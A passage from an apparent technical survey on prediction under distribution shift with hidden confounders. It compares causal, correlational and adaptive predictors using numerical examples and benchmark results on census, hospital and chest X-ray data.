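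The lower rows show that extrapolation harms prediction. Without any training shifts, the summaries of the training environments differ only by chance. The contextual predictor presumably fits coefficients to some of these chance differences and then applies them to summaries far outside the training range. EACS always uses regressions from its library, so an unfamiliar summary can at worst lead it to select a bad one.

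The contextual predictor therefore has stricter requirements for its training data. The data needs to include enough environments to estimate how each coefficient changes, and the shifts between them should cover the range of later shifts.

### Bicycle rentals and census incomes

Zuo and Wang tested both approaches on the Washington, D.C., bicycle rental data, treating each of 730 days as an environment. They predicted a transformed rental count from temperature, feeling temperature, humidity and wind speed, and summarized each day by the means, standard deviations and partial correlations of these four inputs. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks and predicted each block from the other four.

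| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Lasso | 35.09 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

EACS reduced error by about 4% relative to least squares and about 13% relative to the contextual predictor. Anchor regression could not do much better than least squares because cross-validation on average error chose γ = 1 in every block. Invariant causal prediction found no set of inputs with a stable relation to rentals, so it predicted the average.

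These are favorable conditions for a contextual predictor, with four inputs, hundreds of environments and training days from both years. Part of its gain may also come from the term cu in the formula, which does not change the coefficients on hourly weather. A day's average temperature and humidity probably carry information about the season, and so about unmeasured influences that all the hours of that day share. The comparison does not separate this gain from the gain of adapting the coefficients. A rental company would also need a weather forecast to use either method in the morning, because the summaries describe the whole day.

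The second data set had more inputs and fewer environments. It contained 1.66 million census records from 2018, with 51 environments (the US states and Puerto Rico), and the task was to predict the logarithm of a person's income. Turning categories such as occupation into separate columns gave 590 inputs, too many to fit a regression on every subset. Zuo and Wang used a version of EACS that multiplies each input by a state-specific weight between 0 and 1, then predicts income with a linear model shared by all states. A neural network learned how to summarize each state's records.

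The contextual predictor had an error of 0.6134 and EACS 0.6140, compared with 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6165 for least squares. Adapting to each state barely reduced the error on this task. The four errors differ by at most about half a percent, much less than the variation between groups of held-out states.

Adapting could do a great deal of harm, though. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with a fixed list of averages, standard deviations and category shares, EACS still had an error of 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.1792. About four fifths of its excess error over least squares came from Alaska, where its error was 24.11, against 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. A user could see that without income data from Alaska, and so could at least check for an unusual summary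 and return to a fixed predictor.

### Reweighting hidden groups

Another approach starts from an assumption about what has changed. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider populations made up of the same hidden groups in different proportions. Everything else stays the same within each group, including the relation between X and Y. The best predictor for the new population is then

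```
P_new(Y | x)  ∝  sum over h of  P(Y | x, h) × P(h | x) × P_new(h) / P(h)
```

where probabilities without a subscript refer to the training population. The last factor gives more weight to groups that have become more common.

In the earlier example of two hospitals, the sepsis flag is wrong at both for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At the first hospital, 30% of patients have sepsis, and 67.6% of flagged patients die. The second hospital flags 66% of its patients, so 70% of all its patients must have sepsis, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Reweighting the patients with and without sepsis to match that rate gives the correct mortality among the second hospital's flagged patients, 77.3%, without any record of who died there.

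This calculation used the flag's error rates and the mortality of patients with and without sepsis. Neither can be computed directly when sepsis is unrecorded. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover such quantities using two additional variables in the training data. The first is a proxy for the hidden group. For example, the region where a patient lives can be a proxy for income. The second is a "concept" through which X affects Y within each group, such as a physician's summary of the presence and spread of an infection. They need only X from the new population.

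For training patients with the same value of the concept, the method makes a table of how often each combination of X and the proxy occurs. It makes a second table that counts only the patients who also had a particular outcome, such as death. Among patients with the same concept value, X, the proxy and the outcome are unrelated within each hidden group. The second table therefore has the same components as the first, one for each group, each multiplied by that group's death rate. An eigendecomposition, which separates a matrix into such components, recovers each group's death rate and distribution of the proxy. The remaining probabilities follow from linear equations.

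This works only if the hidden variable is discrete, X and the proxy each have at least as many categories as there are groups, and the groups have different death rates. The decomposition does not show which group is which, but that doesn't matter because the formula sums over all of them.

In simulations, one hidden group made up 10% of the training population and 90% of the new one. With discrete inputs, adaptation reduced the typical error in the predicted probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. With continuous inputs, a neural network based on the same assumptions replaced the eigendecomposition. The table gives the probability that each model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

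| Method | Score in the new population |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.686 |
| Covariate shift weighting | 0.327 |
| Label shift weighting | 0.685 |
| Latent shift adaptation | 0.813 |
| The same, with the hidden group recorded in training | 0.917 |
| Training on outcomes from the new population | 0.919 |

If the hidden group is recorded in training, adaptation works almost as well without outcomes from the new population as with them. Estimating the group from a noisy proxy lost nearly half of the possible gain. A similar network without the assumed structure scored 0.673, so the gain came from the assumptions about the concept and the proxy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are typically untestable because they concern an unobserved variable.

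Later methods relax some of the requirements. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) explains that methods that use proxies to handle hidden confounding often avoid estimating the hidden variable itself. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) uses this idea to adapt predictions without recovering the distributions that involve the hidden variable. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) shows that a robust predictor can still be identifiable when the proxies cannot distinguish all the hidden groups, if the differences between populations meet a certain condition.

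Zuo and Wang point out that this kind of adaptation assumes the shift acts only through the hidden variable and leaves the proxy relationships intact. EACS, by contrast, needs training examples in which proxies failed. The method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues does not use the training proxy at the new hospital, so a change in how that hospital records the proxy does not affect the predictions. There, the method relies on X for evidence about the hidden group, so the relation between X and the group has to stay the same.

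Suppose the second hospital also had a sepsis rate of 30%, and flagged 66% of all patients only because it wrongly flagged 56% of those without sepsis. Then 44.5% of flagged patients would die. The method would still predict 77.3%, further from the truth than the unadapted prediction of 67.6%.

### Recomputing the confounding from the new inputs

The last approach assumes that the inputs have shifted and the confounding has not. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, split the outcome into the causal effect βX and a remainder, which in the numerical model is 2H + noise. They assume that the covariance between X and this remainder, K, is the same in the new population as in training. The prediction for a new patient is

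```
βx + K × (x - mean of X) / (variance of X)
```

with the mean and variance taken from the new population's inputs. The first term is the causal predictor. The second is the best linear estimate of the remainder from x, and it uses X as evidence about H to the extent that X is informative in that population.

In the numerical model, β is 1 and K is 2. At the two hospitals, the noise in X had variance 1 and 3, so X had variance 2 and 4. The formula gives slopes of 1 + 2/2 = 2 and 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, the same as separate regressions at each hospital. If X shifts by t, so that X = t + H + noise, the prediction is 2x − t and the risk is 3 for every t. The causal predictor's risk is also constant in this case, but it is 5.

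To estimate β and K, García Meixide and Ríos Insua regress Y on X and on the difference between X and its average in the same environment. The regression on the hospital's average in the sign-reversal example had the same form. Differences between the environments' averages determine β, much as they do when an analyst uses the environment as an instrument. Variation within environments determines K.

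The estimates therefore depend on why the training environments differ. If the batches in the numerical model differed in the mean of H instead, the regression would return β = 3 and K = −2, and the prediction in a population with average t would be 2x + t. García Meixide and Ríos Insua exclude this case from their model, but the resulting predictor is still optimal if the mean of H shifts again.

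| Predictor | Risk if X shifts by t | Risk if H shifts by t |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 5 | 5 + 4t² |
| Least squares, slope 5/3 | 3.22 + 0.44t² | 3.22 + 1.78t² |
| Adapted, training batches differed in X | 3 | 3 + 4t² |
| Adapted, training batches differed in H | 3 + 4t² | 3 |

Adaptation has a lower risk than every fixed predictor in the table, however large the shift, if the new shift is of the same kind as the training shifts. If it is of the other kind, adaptation moves the predictions in the wrong direction, and an adapted predictor trained on shifts in X does worse than least squares once the mean of H moves by more than about 0.32. The new inputs cannot show which kind of shift occurred, because both kinds raise the mean of X by t and leave the rest of its distribution unchanged.

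A change in the link between H and X also violates the assumption that K is constant. If the link reverses, so that X = A − H + noise, X has the same mean and variance as in the pooled training data. The formula then gives the least-squares line, with its risk of 9.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua give an example from SPRINT, a multi-site clinical trial. They predicted kidney function from blood pressure at one hospital, using both measurements from two others, and report much better predictions than least squares gave. The example has only one input and three hospitals, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

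*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) adds a Bayesian version that gives a range for each prediction. In its simulation, the outcome was Y = X − 2H + noise, where H was the hidden confounder and X was half of H plus a little noise. X then shifted by 3 in the new population. The causal effect of X is 1, but within a population Y falls by about 2.4 for each unit of X, because a high X mostly indicates a high H. The causal predictor is right on average, but its risk is 1.01, compared with about 0.15 for the best prediction from X. The method's 95% intervals contained 96% of the outcomes in the new population.

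This approach must be trained on environments whose average inputs differ in enough directions. A model with p inputs and an intercept needs p + 1 environments whose averages are linearly independent, counting the intercept as an input that always equals 1. Any further environments can have any averages. A model whose only input is blood pressure needs two hospitals with different average blood pressures, while a model that uses all 590 columns of the census data needs 591 populations. If the averages differ only slightly, the original method's estimates become erratic, and the Bayesian version relies more on its prior, which pulls β and K toward zero.

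## Which shifts real data show, and which predictor has done better

In the numerical model, which predictor does better depends on the type and size of the shift, so the choice in practice depends on the shifts that real hospitals, states and schools go through. Most of the evidence comes from survey answers and medical records. Researchers train models on data from some groups of people and test them on others.

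### Sixteen prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest test of this kind. It compares causal inputs with all available inputs on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set is divided into domains, such as regions, schools or types of health insurance. The models are trained on some domains and tested on a different one.

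Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, relying on published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is very unlikely to affect it. A wider set of "arguably causal" inputs also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome might affect them too. Five tasks had anti-causal inputs, which the outcome causes. For diabetes diagnosis, the causal inputs were education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Diet, exercise and body mass index were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

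| Outcome | Held-out population | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hypertension | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of inputs, they trained up to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and five causal methods such as IRM and REx. They tried 50 settings of each and chose among them by accuracy in the training domains. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

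In all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error, the models with all inputs were the most accurate both inside and outside the training domains. Models with the arguably causal inputs came second, and models with the causal inputs came last. In 7 tasks, the models with all inputs lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than those with causal inputs. The model with causal inputs lost less accuracy only when predicting death in hospital, where it gave the more common answer for everyone.

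The size of the advantage varied a lot between tasks. In predicting whether someone in New England earned at least $56,000, accuracy ranged from about 60% to about 80%, and the models that used all inputs were the most accurate. For unemployment, every set of inputs was about 95% or 96% accurate in the held-out group, and predicting that nobody was unemployed was almost as accurate. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight.

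Reddy and colleagues repeated part of the comparison and reported accuracy in new domains, averaged over several of the same tasks. Group DRO, one of their methods, minimizes the error in the worst training group.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
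| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| REx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. With boosted trees, these raise accuracy by 6.8 points, and the remaining inputs add only 0.3. For three of the five methods, the remaining inputs lower accuracy slightly. These figures are averages over models with random settings rather than carefully tuned ones, which may be why they differ from Nastl and Hardt's result. The exact figures are also uncertain, because slides for the 2026 conference version of *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, list higher accuracies in new domains for the neural network (80.89) and Group DRO (79.64). Still, the evidence against discarding plausible causes is much stronger than the evidence for keeping inputs that have no effect on the outcome.

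Some inputs with no causal effect on the outcome did help, however. Nastl and Hardt found that a person's state of residence improved predictions of hypertension in the new domain, and the hospital improved predictions of sepsis. They suggest that the state reflects socioeconomic status and that hospitals serve populations with different risks. If so, both inputs are proxies for something unmeasured. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones also improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Alone, the anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant answer inside the training domains, and they did extremely badly outside them in two of the tasks.

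A few misclassified inputs would not change these results. For most of the tasks, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the inputs, and almost none did significantly better in the new domain than the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether students in an online learning program answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding, although the skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this, but one possibility is hidden confounding. If teachers give harder skills to stronger students, the weight a predictor gives a skill partly reflects who practices it, and another school may assign skills differently.

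### Causal inputs without the causal predictor

Nastl and Hardt tested causal-features models and invariance methods. They did not test the causal predictor, E[Y | do(X = x)], which differs from both when a confounder is hidden. They acknowledge that the relations between their causal inputs and the outcomes might be confounded.

The diabetes task very probably has this problem, because its 25 inputs do not include age, which affects both marital status and the risk of diabetes. In a model with only the four causal inputs, the weight on being widowed would probably partly reflect old age. High blood pressure also becomes more common with age, so it can help predict diabetes both as a proxy for age and as an effect of the disease.

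Nastl and Hardt would have needed experiments or instruments to estimate the causal predictor. The domain label could serve as an instrument only if it affected the outcome solely through the inputs. That is implausible for race, education or disability, which define the domains in some of these tasks.

Eight tasks had enough training domains to use the invariance methods, and no causal method improved on a standard model with the arguably causal inputs in any of them. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it found causes in only one. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. It identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

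Some of these failures may occur because the search is computationally hard. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which the data contain enough information to identify the invariant relation, but no fast algorithm can find it if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. On synthetic data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as an exhaustive search. Their worst-case argument does not show that the 16 tasks are hard in this sense.

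### How strong a shift has to be

Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations with three inputs: a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, and a variable related to it only through a confounder. The cause and the effect have confounders too. The researchers trained models on 1,000 samples, then shifted one variable at a time by up to 10 standard deviations of the noise.

The model with all three inputs was the most accurate for every type of shift except one. When only the effect of the outcome shifted, the model that used the cause alone did better once the shift was strong. This broadly agrees with the numerical model, where the causal predictor also has the lower risk only when the shift in the mean of X is large.

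But the design favored the model with all inputs in two ways. Every shift changed a variable's average, and none weakened or reversed a link between variables, which is more dangerous for a correlational predictor. The models also had to predict only whether the outcome was above zero. After a large shift in a cause, nearly all outcomes can be on the same side of zero, and then even a poor model is almost always right. A simulation can show the effects of the shifts its designers chose, but it cannot establish how common those shifts are.

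### Why the correlations held

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for their results on real data. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the best prediction for each combination is the same in both. A flexible model with enough data comes close to these predictions, and removing inputs cannot improve the best possible prediction.

This explanation requires the outcome to have the same distribution given the inputs everywhere, and a shift in a hidden confounder would change that distribution. But accuracy on a yes-or-no question may not reveal the change, because the best answer for a given combination of inputs changes only if the probability of the outcome crosses 50%. In the earlier sepsis example, 67.6% of flagged patients die at one hospital and 77.3% at the other. Predicting death for flagged patients is the most accurate choice at both, but a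 doctor at the second hospital who needs the probability itself would find the first hospital's estimate almost 10 points too low.

Causal relations can also vary between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research which found that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. They add that social scientists generally see no reason to expect causal relations to be universal. The worst-case theorem for the causal predictor assumes that the outcome's equation does not change in this way.

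### Signs of hidden confounding in the benchmarks

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of predictors that use all inputs to shifts in hidden confounders. On eight of the tasks, they used mutual information to estimate how much the domain reveals about the inputs, the outcome, the inputs once the outcome is known, and the outcome once the inputs are known. A shift in the distribution of a hidden confounder would usually make the last of these greater than zero. All four estimates were above zero on every data set.

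The fourth estimate can't be right as printed. It is about 2 on seven of the eight data sets, but learning the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of information. The other three estimates imply a different value, because there are two ways to add up what the inputs and the outcome together reveal about the domain E:

```
I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)
```

Solving for I(Y; E | X) gives the last column of this table.

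| Task | Inputs, I(X; E) | Outcome, I(Y; E) | Outcome given inputs, as reported | Outcome given inputs, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 0.019 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 0.030 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Diabetes | 0.022 | 0.048 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.097 | 0.068 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Income | 0.147 | 0.075 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 0.183 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
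| Student answers | 0.306 | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Public health coverage | 0.222 | 0.412 | 1.945 | 0.421 |

The implied values are all positive, which supports the claim that the relation between inputs and outcome changes. But they are much smaller than the reported values, and for unemployment and food stamps the inputs change more than the relation does. The implied values are also uncertain because each combines three estimates that may be biased. Reddy and colleagues tested whether their estimates differ from zero by repeating them on random subsets of the data, but this test would not reveal a bias common to all the subsets.

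Even a real change in Y given X may have a cause other than a hidden confounder. It could come from an unmeasured variable that affects only the outcome, or from a change in the outcome's own equation, such as new eligibility rules for food stamps.

However, a confounder is easy to identify in two of the tasks with large implied values. The hypertension task separates people by body mass index, which is not among the 18 inputs. Being overweight raises blood pressure and also increases the risk of diabetes, which is one of the causal inputs. The new domain therefore has a higher average value of a hidden confounder, which is the shift that most favors the correlational predictor in the numerical model. The public coverage task separates people by disability status. Disability affects income and employment, which are inputs, and can also qualify someone for public health insurance.

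In both tasks, the predictor that used all inputs was the most accurate in the new domain, as the argument for correlational predictors implies. Even so, its accuracy on public coverage fell from about 80% in the training domain to about 70% outside it.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

In 2025, however, Salaudeen and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks don't seriously test correlational predictors, because they contain no shift that breaks the correlations ERM uses. "Accuracy on the line" means that models with higher accuracy in the training domain also have higher accuracy in the new one. If a shift had broken the correlations, the models that relied on them most should have lost the most accuracy, and the models should rank differently in the two domains.

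In the averages from Reddy and colleagues, the five methods rank in the same order inside and outside the training domains when they use all inputs, from boosted trees (85.22 inside, 77.00 outside) to REx (59.74 and 63.06). On these tasks, choosing the most accurate model in the training domains would also have picked the best one for the new domain.

The tasks also leave out some of the changes a deployed model might encounter. In the survey data, people in different domains answered largely the same questions, so an input usually meant the same thing in training and testing. The two tasks based on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, split patients by insurance type, not by hospital. None of the tasks covers what happens once doctors start acting on a model's predictions.

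This makes the benchmarks weaker evidence about what happens when a correlation no longer holds. The finding that correlations held across regions, levels of education and types of insurance still matters, because many models will face exactly these differences. Nastl and Hardt conclude that it is up to advocates of causal methods to find real data on which their methods do better.

### Correlations that broke in hospitals

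Nastl and Hardt describe two medical cases where such data might be found. In the first, researchers in the 1990s used records from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others because the hospitals had a policy of sending them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. A model that learned this association would recommend treating patients with asthma at home, without the care that had protected them.

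An ordinary causal predictor would also fail here. Under the hospitals' policy, asthma did lead to intensive care and so to a lower risk of death, and the causal effect of asthma on death includes this path. A useful predictor would estimate the risk if a patient stays at home, which requires modeling the effects of both the treatment and asthma.

The second case comes from the same intensive-care database as two of the 16 tasks. Researchers trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, the recorded measurements changed fundamentally and the models' accuracy dropped significantly. Accuracy remained surprisingly stable when the researchers grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into one input.

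Nastl and Hardt suggest that this could be evidence for causal modeling if the groups reflect causal relationships. But the grouping may have restored the old meaning of the inputs, which would help any predictor. The comparison with their own tasks shows that, in one database, correlations held when the type of insurance changed but not when the recording system changed.

### Reversing a link in chest X-rays

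Bellot and van der Schaar constructed a shift that breaks a correlation. They combined chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with others from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. Images from the two sources differ visibly, for instance along the top edge. In the two training environments, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia patients came from the NIH, compared with only 10% in the test data.

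The source of an image acts much like a hidden confounder in this experiment, because it affects how the image looks and is associated with the diagnosis. The test data reverse the association between source and diagnosis. The strength of that association also differs slightly between the two training environments, and an invariance method can use this difference as some evidence that the association is unstable.

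The table shows training accuracy and then test accuracy for this experiment and two others by the same authors, published in 2022. DANN trains a neural network so that its internal features do not reveal the environment, and DIRM is the authors' own method, based on equal gradients. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Method | Pneumonia | Parkinson's disease | Heart failure survival |
|---|---|---|---|
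| ERM | 91.6 → 52.7 | 95.5 → 62.8 | 93.2 → 75.4 |
| Group DRO | 91.2 → 53.0 | 94.0 → 69.9 | 90.4 → 75.2 |
| DANN | 91.3 → 57.7 | 91.6 → 51.4 | 89.0 → 73.8 |
| IRM | 89.3 → 58.6 | 93.7 → 71.4 | 91.7 → 75.6 |
| REx | 87.6 → 57.7 | 92.1 → 72.5 | 91.1 → 75.1 |
| DIRM | 84.4 → 63.1 | 93.0 → 72.4 | 91.2 → 77.6 |

On the X-rays, ERM was hardly better than guessing after the reversal. DIRM's accuracy was 10.4 points higher, but at 63.1% it would still be of little use for diagnosis, so DIRM had removed only part of the dependence on the source.

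How much this matters depends on how often links reverse. If the training accuracies are a fair guide to hospitals where nothing changes, DIRM is 7.2 points less accurate than ERM there. ERM would then have the higher average accuracy unless more than about 41% of new hospitals had the reversed link. The experiment can't be used to estimate that percentage, because Bellot and van der Schaar set the proportions themselves. Constructed shifts provide good evidence of how badly a model can fail, but not of how likely the failure is.

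In the Parkinson's experiment, the models learned from recordings of patients saying vowels, numbers and words, then classified vowel recordings from new patients. DIRM, IRM and REx all did about 9 or 10 points better than ERM. Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge that ERM's errors might come from the type of recording or from chance associations in a data set of only 120 examples. If chance associations are the cause, a penalty could help simply by limiting how closely the model fits the training data.

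The heart failure experiment, in which every patient's age was deleted, is the closest to this report's subject because the confounder is known and the differences between the five studies arose naturally. DIRM beat ERM by only 2.2 points, with standard deviations of about 1 point for each. IRM, REx and Group DRO were all within half a point of ERM.

That is roughly what the theory predicts if the studies differ mainly in their patients' ages. But every method lost 13 to 18 points from training to testing, and none of these comparisons explains that loss. Results for models with access to age would have shown how much of it came from hiding age.

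Bellot and van der Schaar also looked at which variables the models relied on. They trained on 100 random pairs of studies from a collection of 33 on heart failure and compared the ten most influential variables across runs. About six of the ten recurred in 80 of the runs with DIRM, compared with about four with ordinary logistic regression. This consistency helps in interpreting a model but does not make its predictions more accurate.

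### Changing the method or changing the data

Constructed image benchmarks let researchers vary how much information the training data contain about an unstable correlation. Zhou and colleagues used three. In the first, models classify colored handwritten digits, and color is a misleading clue to the label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they predict blond hair, which is correlated with sex. In Waterbirds, they classify birds whose type is correlated with the background. The table gives accuracy on the group where a model does worst, such as birds on an unusual background.

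| Training data | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same color link in each environment | 54 | 61 | not reported |
| Digits, very different color links | 76 | 84 | not reported |
| CelebA, strong bias | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| CelebA, bias removed | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Waterbirds, strong bias | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| Waterbirds, bias removed | 84 | 86 | 87 |

When the misleading correlation was strong, IRM and Group DRO did clearly better than ERM. Better training data helped even more. On Waterbirds, removing the bias from the training data raised ERM's accuracy by 16 points, whereas switching from ERM to Group DRO on the biased data raised accuracy by 11. Once the bias was gone, the choice of method made little difference.

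Zhou and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that diverse environments help, but their "high diversity" data for CelebA and Waterbirds lacked the strong shared bias. The digit data are a better test of diversity because their environments differ in how color relates to the label.

In the first row, color has the same relation to the label in every environment, so comparing environments cannot reveal that the relation is unstable. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. Yet IRM was 7 points more accurate than ERM. Its penalty presumably helped for some reason other than finding an invariant relation, much as weight averaging accounted for most of the gain in the earlier experiments on text. An invariance method's success on a constructed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it has found a causal relation.

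The amount of training data also mattered. In another experiment with colored digits, ERM trained on 500 images was 13 points less accurate than a model trained on gray versions of the same digits. With 2,000 images, the difference was 3 points, and IRM was only 1 point more accurate than ERM.

### Causal guidance on census data

The most direct challenge to Nastl and Hardt's conclusion comes from US census data of the kind they used. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds new inputs from existing ones, for instance by multiplying or dividing them. The system first estimates a causal graph and labels each input as a direct cause of the outcome, an indirect cause or neither. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for useful combinations, favoring combinations of causes.

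The table compares CAFE with a model that used the original inputs and with GRFG, a similar search method without a causal graph. It shows F1 scores in the training population and then in the new one.

| Shift | Original inputs | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 | 0.812 → 0.633 | 0.799 → 0.737 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 | 0.750 → 0.392 | 0.804 → 0.765 |
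| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 | 0.757 → 0.371 | 0.789 → 0.721 |

In the first two rows, CAFE scored slightly lower than the original inputs in California and clearly higher in the new state, as one would expect of a more robust predictor. In the third row, CAFE was already 0.10 ahead in the 2014 data, so most of its 0.12 lead in 2018 probably comes from CAFE being a better model in general.

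CAFE tests whether a mild preference for causes helps when a system constructs new inputs. It keeps the non-causal inputs, so these results are compatible with the finding that using all inputs works best. It also assumes no hidden confounders, so it does not estimate the causal predictor considered here.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from that preference. In a test that did not involve the census shifts, Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the causal graph with groups based on correlation, which lowered the score by as much as 8%. GRFG is a poor substitute for that comparison on the census shifts because it seems to have nearly stopped distinguishing between people, perhaps because some constructed inputs took extreme values in the new data. It scored 0.371 and 0.392. If these scores average the F1 of both answers, as in the rest of the paper, a model that gives everyone the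 same answer would score 0.37 when 59% of people have that answer.

Malarkkan and colleagues also simulated shifts by adding random noise to the inputs. At the highest noise level, CAFE's performance fell by 22% and GRFG's by 59%. Noise in a recorded value differs from a change in the input itself because the outcome does not respond to the noise. If noise of variance w affects only the recorded X in the numerical model, the causal predictor's risk is 5 + w and the least-squares risk is 3.67 + 2.78w. The causal predictor does better once w exceeds 0.75, but only because its coefficient is smaller. The noise would add the same risk to any regression with a coefficient of 1, whatever the reason for that coefficient.

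Malarkkan and colleagues deleted true causes of the outcome from a synthetic version of an industrial data set. A deleted cause becomes a hidden confounder if it also affects another input. CAFE's advantage over GRFG was 4.3% with one cause missing and 1.2% with three. When they instead changed how strongly the causes affected the outcome, CAFE still outperformed GRFG after small and moderate changes, but not after the largest.

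## What can be known about a shift before deployment

The comparisons on real data give some idea of which shifts are common, but a hospital about to install a survival model faces one particular shift and usually has to choose a predictor before seeing any outcomes. It can ask staff how the new site works, look at the new patients' inputs, perhaps collect a few outcomes, and test the model against shifts that seem plausible.

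### Marking expected changes on a causal diagram

People who know a hospital can often name what will be different at the next one, even if they can't guess by how much. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) turns this knowledge into a criterion for choosing a predictor. Users draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and mark every arrow whose effect may differ between populations. If the whole equation for a variable may change, they mark all the arrows into it.

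Their example simplifies a real case. A model diagnosed pneumonia very accurately from chest X-rays at the medical center where researchers had developed it, but much less accurately at similar centers. It had learned to rely on the style of the images, such as their orientation and coloring. In the diagram, pneumonia and style both affect the X-ray. The hospital department affects style because each department has its own equipment and protocols. The department is also related to pneumonia because departments see different patients. It is unrecorded, so it is a hidden confounder. The user marks the arrow from department to style.

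Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the relation between a set of inputs and the outcome is stable if the equation for the outcome is stable and no open path between the inputs and the outcome contains a marked arrow. A path is open if it still carries an association once the inputs are known. Here the path from pneumonia through department to style is open and contains the marked arrow, so a regression on the image and its style can change from one hospital to the next. Removing style from the inputs would not help, because the image still shows it. Recording the department would help, because once the department is known, style carries no further information about pneumonia through it.

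Suppose that half the images come from intensive care, where 50% of patients have pneumonia, and half from a clinic, where 10% do. Each department uses its own orientation, and a shadow on the lung is nine times as common with pneumonia as without. The correlational predictor gives a patient with a shadow a 90% chance of pneumonia if the image has the intensive care orientation and 50% if it has the clinic's. At a new hospital where the two departments use the opposite orientations, it swaps these predictions. The predictor that treats orientation as set by intervention gives 79% to every patient with a shadow, at every hospital. That is correct on average, though too low for intensive care and too high for the clinic. A model with access to the department would correctly give 90% in intensive care and 50% in the clinic at every hospital.

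This intervention removes the marked arrow by removing every arrow into style. Ways of removing a marked arrow differ in how much of the remaining information they keep. Suppose the user marks the arrow from H to X in the numerical model. The only stable ordinary regression ignores X and predicts a constant, with a training risk of 12. Intervening on X gives the causal predictor, with a risk of 5. If the user marks only the arrow from A to X, subtracting the shift t from X removes that arrow and keeps the link with H. The resulting prediction, 2x − t, has a risk of 3 and is the adapted predictor that recomputes the confounding from the new inputs.

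The more precise methods need stronger assumptions. An ordinary regression can always be learned from the training data, but a hidden confounder can make the effect of an intervention impossible to estimate. Removing a single arrow from the causal graph usually also requires knowing the form of the equations, for example that they are linear.

A mark on a diagram also doesn't show how large a shift is. The same mark on the arrow from A to X covers a shift of 0.5, for which least squares has the lower risk, and a shift of 5, for which the causal predictor has the lower risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues chose to study arbitrary shifts because limits on shifts are hard to specify and errors in fields such as medicine have serious consequences. They acknowledge a trade-off between worst-case and average performance in their own experiments.

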